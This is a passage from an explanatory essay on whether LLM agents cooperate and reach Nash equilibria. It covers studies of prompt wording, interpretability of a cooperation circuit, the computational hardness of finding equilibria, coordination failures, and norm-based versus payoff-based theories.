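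Within each model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others. Differences between the prompts may partly explain this, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used public goods games and found that cooperation fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. Cooperation rose in both languages when the common pool grew by a larger factor, so the models did respond to payoffs.

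The names of the actions can matter more than the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) had copies of four older open models play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, answering without reasoning first. The study then removed the game's name and changed the payoffs while preserving the equilibria. Finally, it replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

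| Model | Cooperation in the named game | Unnamed, with new payoffs | Unnamed, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the internal state of Llama-3-8B, which processes a prompt in 32 successive layers. When the prompt contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the model favoured defecting for most of the layers, then shifted strongly towards cooperating, and partly shifted back in the last layer. The late shift disappeared when the prompt used neutral labels. By changing one component of the internal state, they could raise the model's probability of cooperating from 0 to more than 90 per cent.

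These models date from 2024, and reasoning weakened the effect. Llama-3-70B almost always defected in the named game when it reasoned before answering. But wording also affects newer models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes social dilemmas as realistic situations and compares versions with and without numerical payoffs. Across 14 models, adding the payoffs made the equilibrium choice 7.7 percentage points more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested prompts with a choice already filled in. How often a model kept this default depended more on whether the wording sounded like permission or an instruction than on which model was tested.

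People are inconsistent in similar ways, as Han and colleagues note, and may choose differently when the same problem is described in another way. Economists still make useful predictions about them. In practice, though, a developer cannot measure a model's preferences with one prompt and assume they will hold under another.

### Can agents find an equilibrium?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but not that players can find one. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No known efficient method finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

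The difficulty resembles that of searching an enormous network of one-way streets, in which each junction has at most one way in and one way out. A driver starts at a junction with a way out but no way in. The route can never return to a junction already visited, so it must reach a dead end, but it may be far too long to follow. PPAD is the class of problems that a computer can efficiently translate into a search of this kind. A problem in this class is PPAD-complete if an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for solving all the others.

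Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) extended the result to two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. They also showed that the problem stays hard if the payoffs change slightly at random, so the difficulty does not depend on carefully chosen payoffs.

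Finding a good equilibrium appears to be even harder. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. It is also NP-hard to determine whether a game has more than one equilibrium.

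*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* concludes that we should not expect real agents to reach an equilibrium if even the fastest computers could not find it in a reasonable time. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets, then so does the difficulty of finding them.

Economists often reply that players will eventually learn to play an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines this reply. After more than seventy years of research, nobody knows a learning process that reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point and whose individual steps are efficient to compute. Some processes always reach an equilibrium, including one that moves the players straight towards a chosen equilibrium, but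 computing the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium itself. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that an efficient process could exist only if every problem in PPAD has an efficient solution. They proved this for two families of processes, but the general question remains open.

These results concern the worst case, and equilibria are easy to compute in many games, including the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and two-player zero-sum games. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that equilibria are easier to compute in two-player repeated games than in single-round games, because the folk theorem shows how to construct them from agreed behaviour and punishments. The worst-case results matter most when agents have many possible actions and the game has no structure that simplifies the computation.

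Language models also miss equilibria that are easy to find. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 random two-player, two-action games with neutral labels, which a student could solve by hand. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 per cent, Llama-3-8B in 8 per cent and Llama-3-70B in none. Huynh and colleagues had newer models play their collective-risk game with five partners that followed fixed rules. The models played the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply was to contribute an equal share, which most of the models did anyway. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing even after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it.

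### Will separate agents choose the same equilibrium?

Even agents that compute perfectly can fail if they expect different equilibria, and by the folk theorem a repeated game can have many. Suppose that in the running example, agent A's developer chose the equal plan of steady cooperation, while agent B's developer chose the unequal plan, in which B alone defects every third round. Both plans punish any departure with permanent defection. Either would be an equilibrium if two patient agents both followed it, but here each agent follows a different plan.

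| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 5 onwards | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

B defects when it thinks it is its turn to, A punishes it, and B then punishes A for punishing. After ten rounds each has scored 13. The equal plan would have given them 20 each, and the unequal plan 14 for A and 23 for B. Both agents therefore do worse than under either plan, although neither has miscalculated. Copies of one program would at least start from the same plan, though decision theorists disagree about how copies should reason.

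Payoffs alone do not determine which plan to follow, so agents need some other cue. In *GT-HarmBench*, models that had to pick the same option without communicating succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. They seem to have relied on focal points (options that stand out), and the order of the options affected the result. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, pairs of different models had to coordinate on either the opera, which one player preferred, or football, which the other did. Eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, regardless of which model had which role, possibly because the prompt listed the opera first.

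Small hints can also coordinate a group. Huynh and colleagues' usual prompt contained two hints to split the target equally. When they removed both, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units. Groups of Qwen3-235B agents now reached the target but earned less, because they contributed far more than they needed to.

### Norms instead of payoffs

If wording and custom have this much influence, a theory of cooperation could start from them. In 2024 Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a theory of appropriateness. It holds that people decide by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and answer from patterns they have learned from others. They seldom calculate payoffs. Approval and disapproval teach and maintain these norms. The theory suits language models well because they learn by completing patterns in text that people wrote.

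A related approach draws on moral psychology and cultural evolution, the study of how customs spread and change. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the cultural evolution researcher Michael Muthukrishna. They plan to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test which human institutions help groups of agents cooperate. Levine's earlier research found that even young children's moral judgements are consistent with asking "What if everybody did that?" A similar sentence helped Piatti and colleagues' agents preserve their lake. Levine and Muthukrishna would also judge agents' norms against standards of fairness, because people enforce food taboos and harmful practices with the same sanctions they use to enforce cooperation.

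Norms explain some of the results above better than payoffs do. A model can infer what kind of situation it is in from the word "Cooperate" but not from "Circle". A habit of contributing one's share would lead agents to contribute even when there is no risk to prevent. But it is hard to think of a human norm that makes agents more cooperative when a prompt calls them selfish. A theory of norms also has to specify in advance which norm a prompt will evoke, because otherwise it can explain almost any result afterwards. Models' moral judgements may also be too inconsistent to base such a theory on. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study in which four leading models changed their judgements in up to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

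### Would norms survive competition?

Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that researchers can learn from how people cooperate, but consider game theory the most natural foundation for agents that each pursue their own objectives. A game theorist can add that norms have to withstand pressure to maximise payoffs, because developers train agents to score well and users replace agents that earn too little. In *CoopEval*, selection by earnings made behaviour less cooperative when no rules supported cooperation. On this view, a norm lasts only if agents do not gain by breaking it, for instance because others punish the offender. Such a norm is an equilibrium, and it solves the problem of choosing between equilibria because agents know which one to expect.

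Defenders of norms can answer that people often enforce them even when doing so leaves them worse off. The Centre for Human Progress cites a study of 15 populations, from foragers to wage workers, in which people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. Jung and colleagues cite evidence that some people keep cooperating after a partner defects, and that these people can keep cooperation from collapsing in the rest of the group. But a developer can remove such habits from a program much faster than a society can lose them.

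Huynh and colleagues' simulation gives some idea of what selection would do. It used the average earnings of five models in mixed groups and assumed that agents copy those that earn more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90 per cent, the selected groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that contributed exact shares.

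Within a group, an agent that contributes less than its partners always earns more than they do, even if the whole group fails as a result. In a larger population, agents also compete with members of successful groups, so a norm of equal shares can survive competition in some populations but not others. The result changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the leading models. The researchers did not train the models further.

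A more decisive experiment would start with agents that follow a norm of contributing even though it lowers their own payoffs, then train each agent on its own payoff in a game where nobody can punish or exclude it. If the agents still contributed after long training, payoff-based theory would be missing something important, whereas if contributions fell to zero, the norm would describe only the agents' initial behavior.

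Researchers could also change payoffs and wording separately in unfamiliar games, and have both sides predict the results beforehand. Game theory would gain support if cooperation appeared and disappeared near the thresholds it predicts, such as a continuation probability of 1/2 for grim trigger in the running example, whatever the actions were called. If behaviour instead depended on the description and hardly changed with the payoffs, that would support norm-based theories. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested came closer to this norm-based pattern. In the random games with neutral labels, where the models had no familiar norm to follow, they usually didn't play the equilibrium either.
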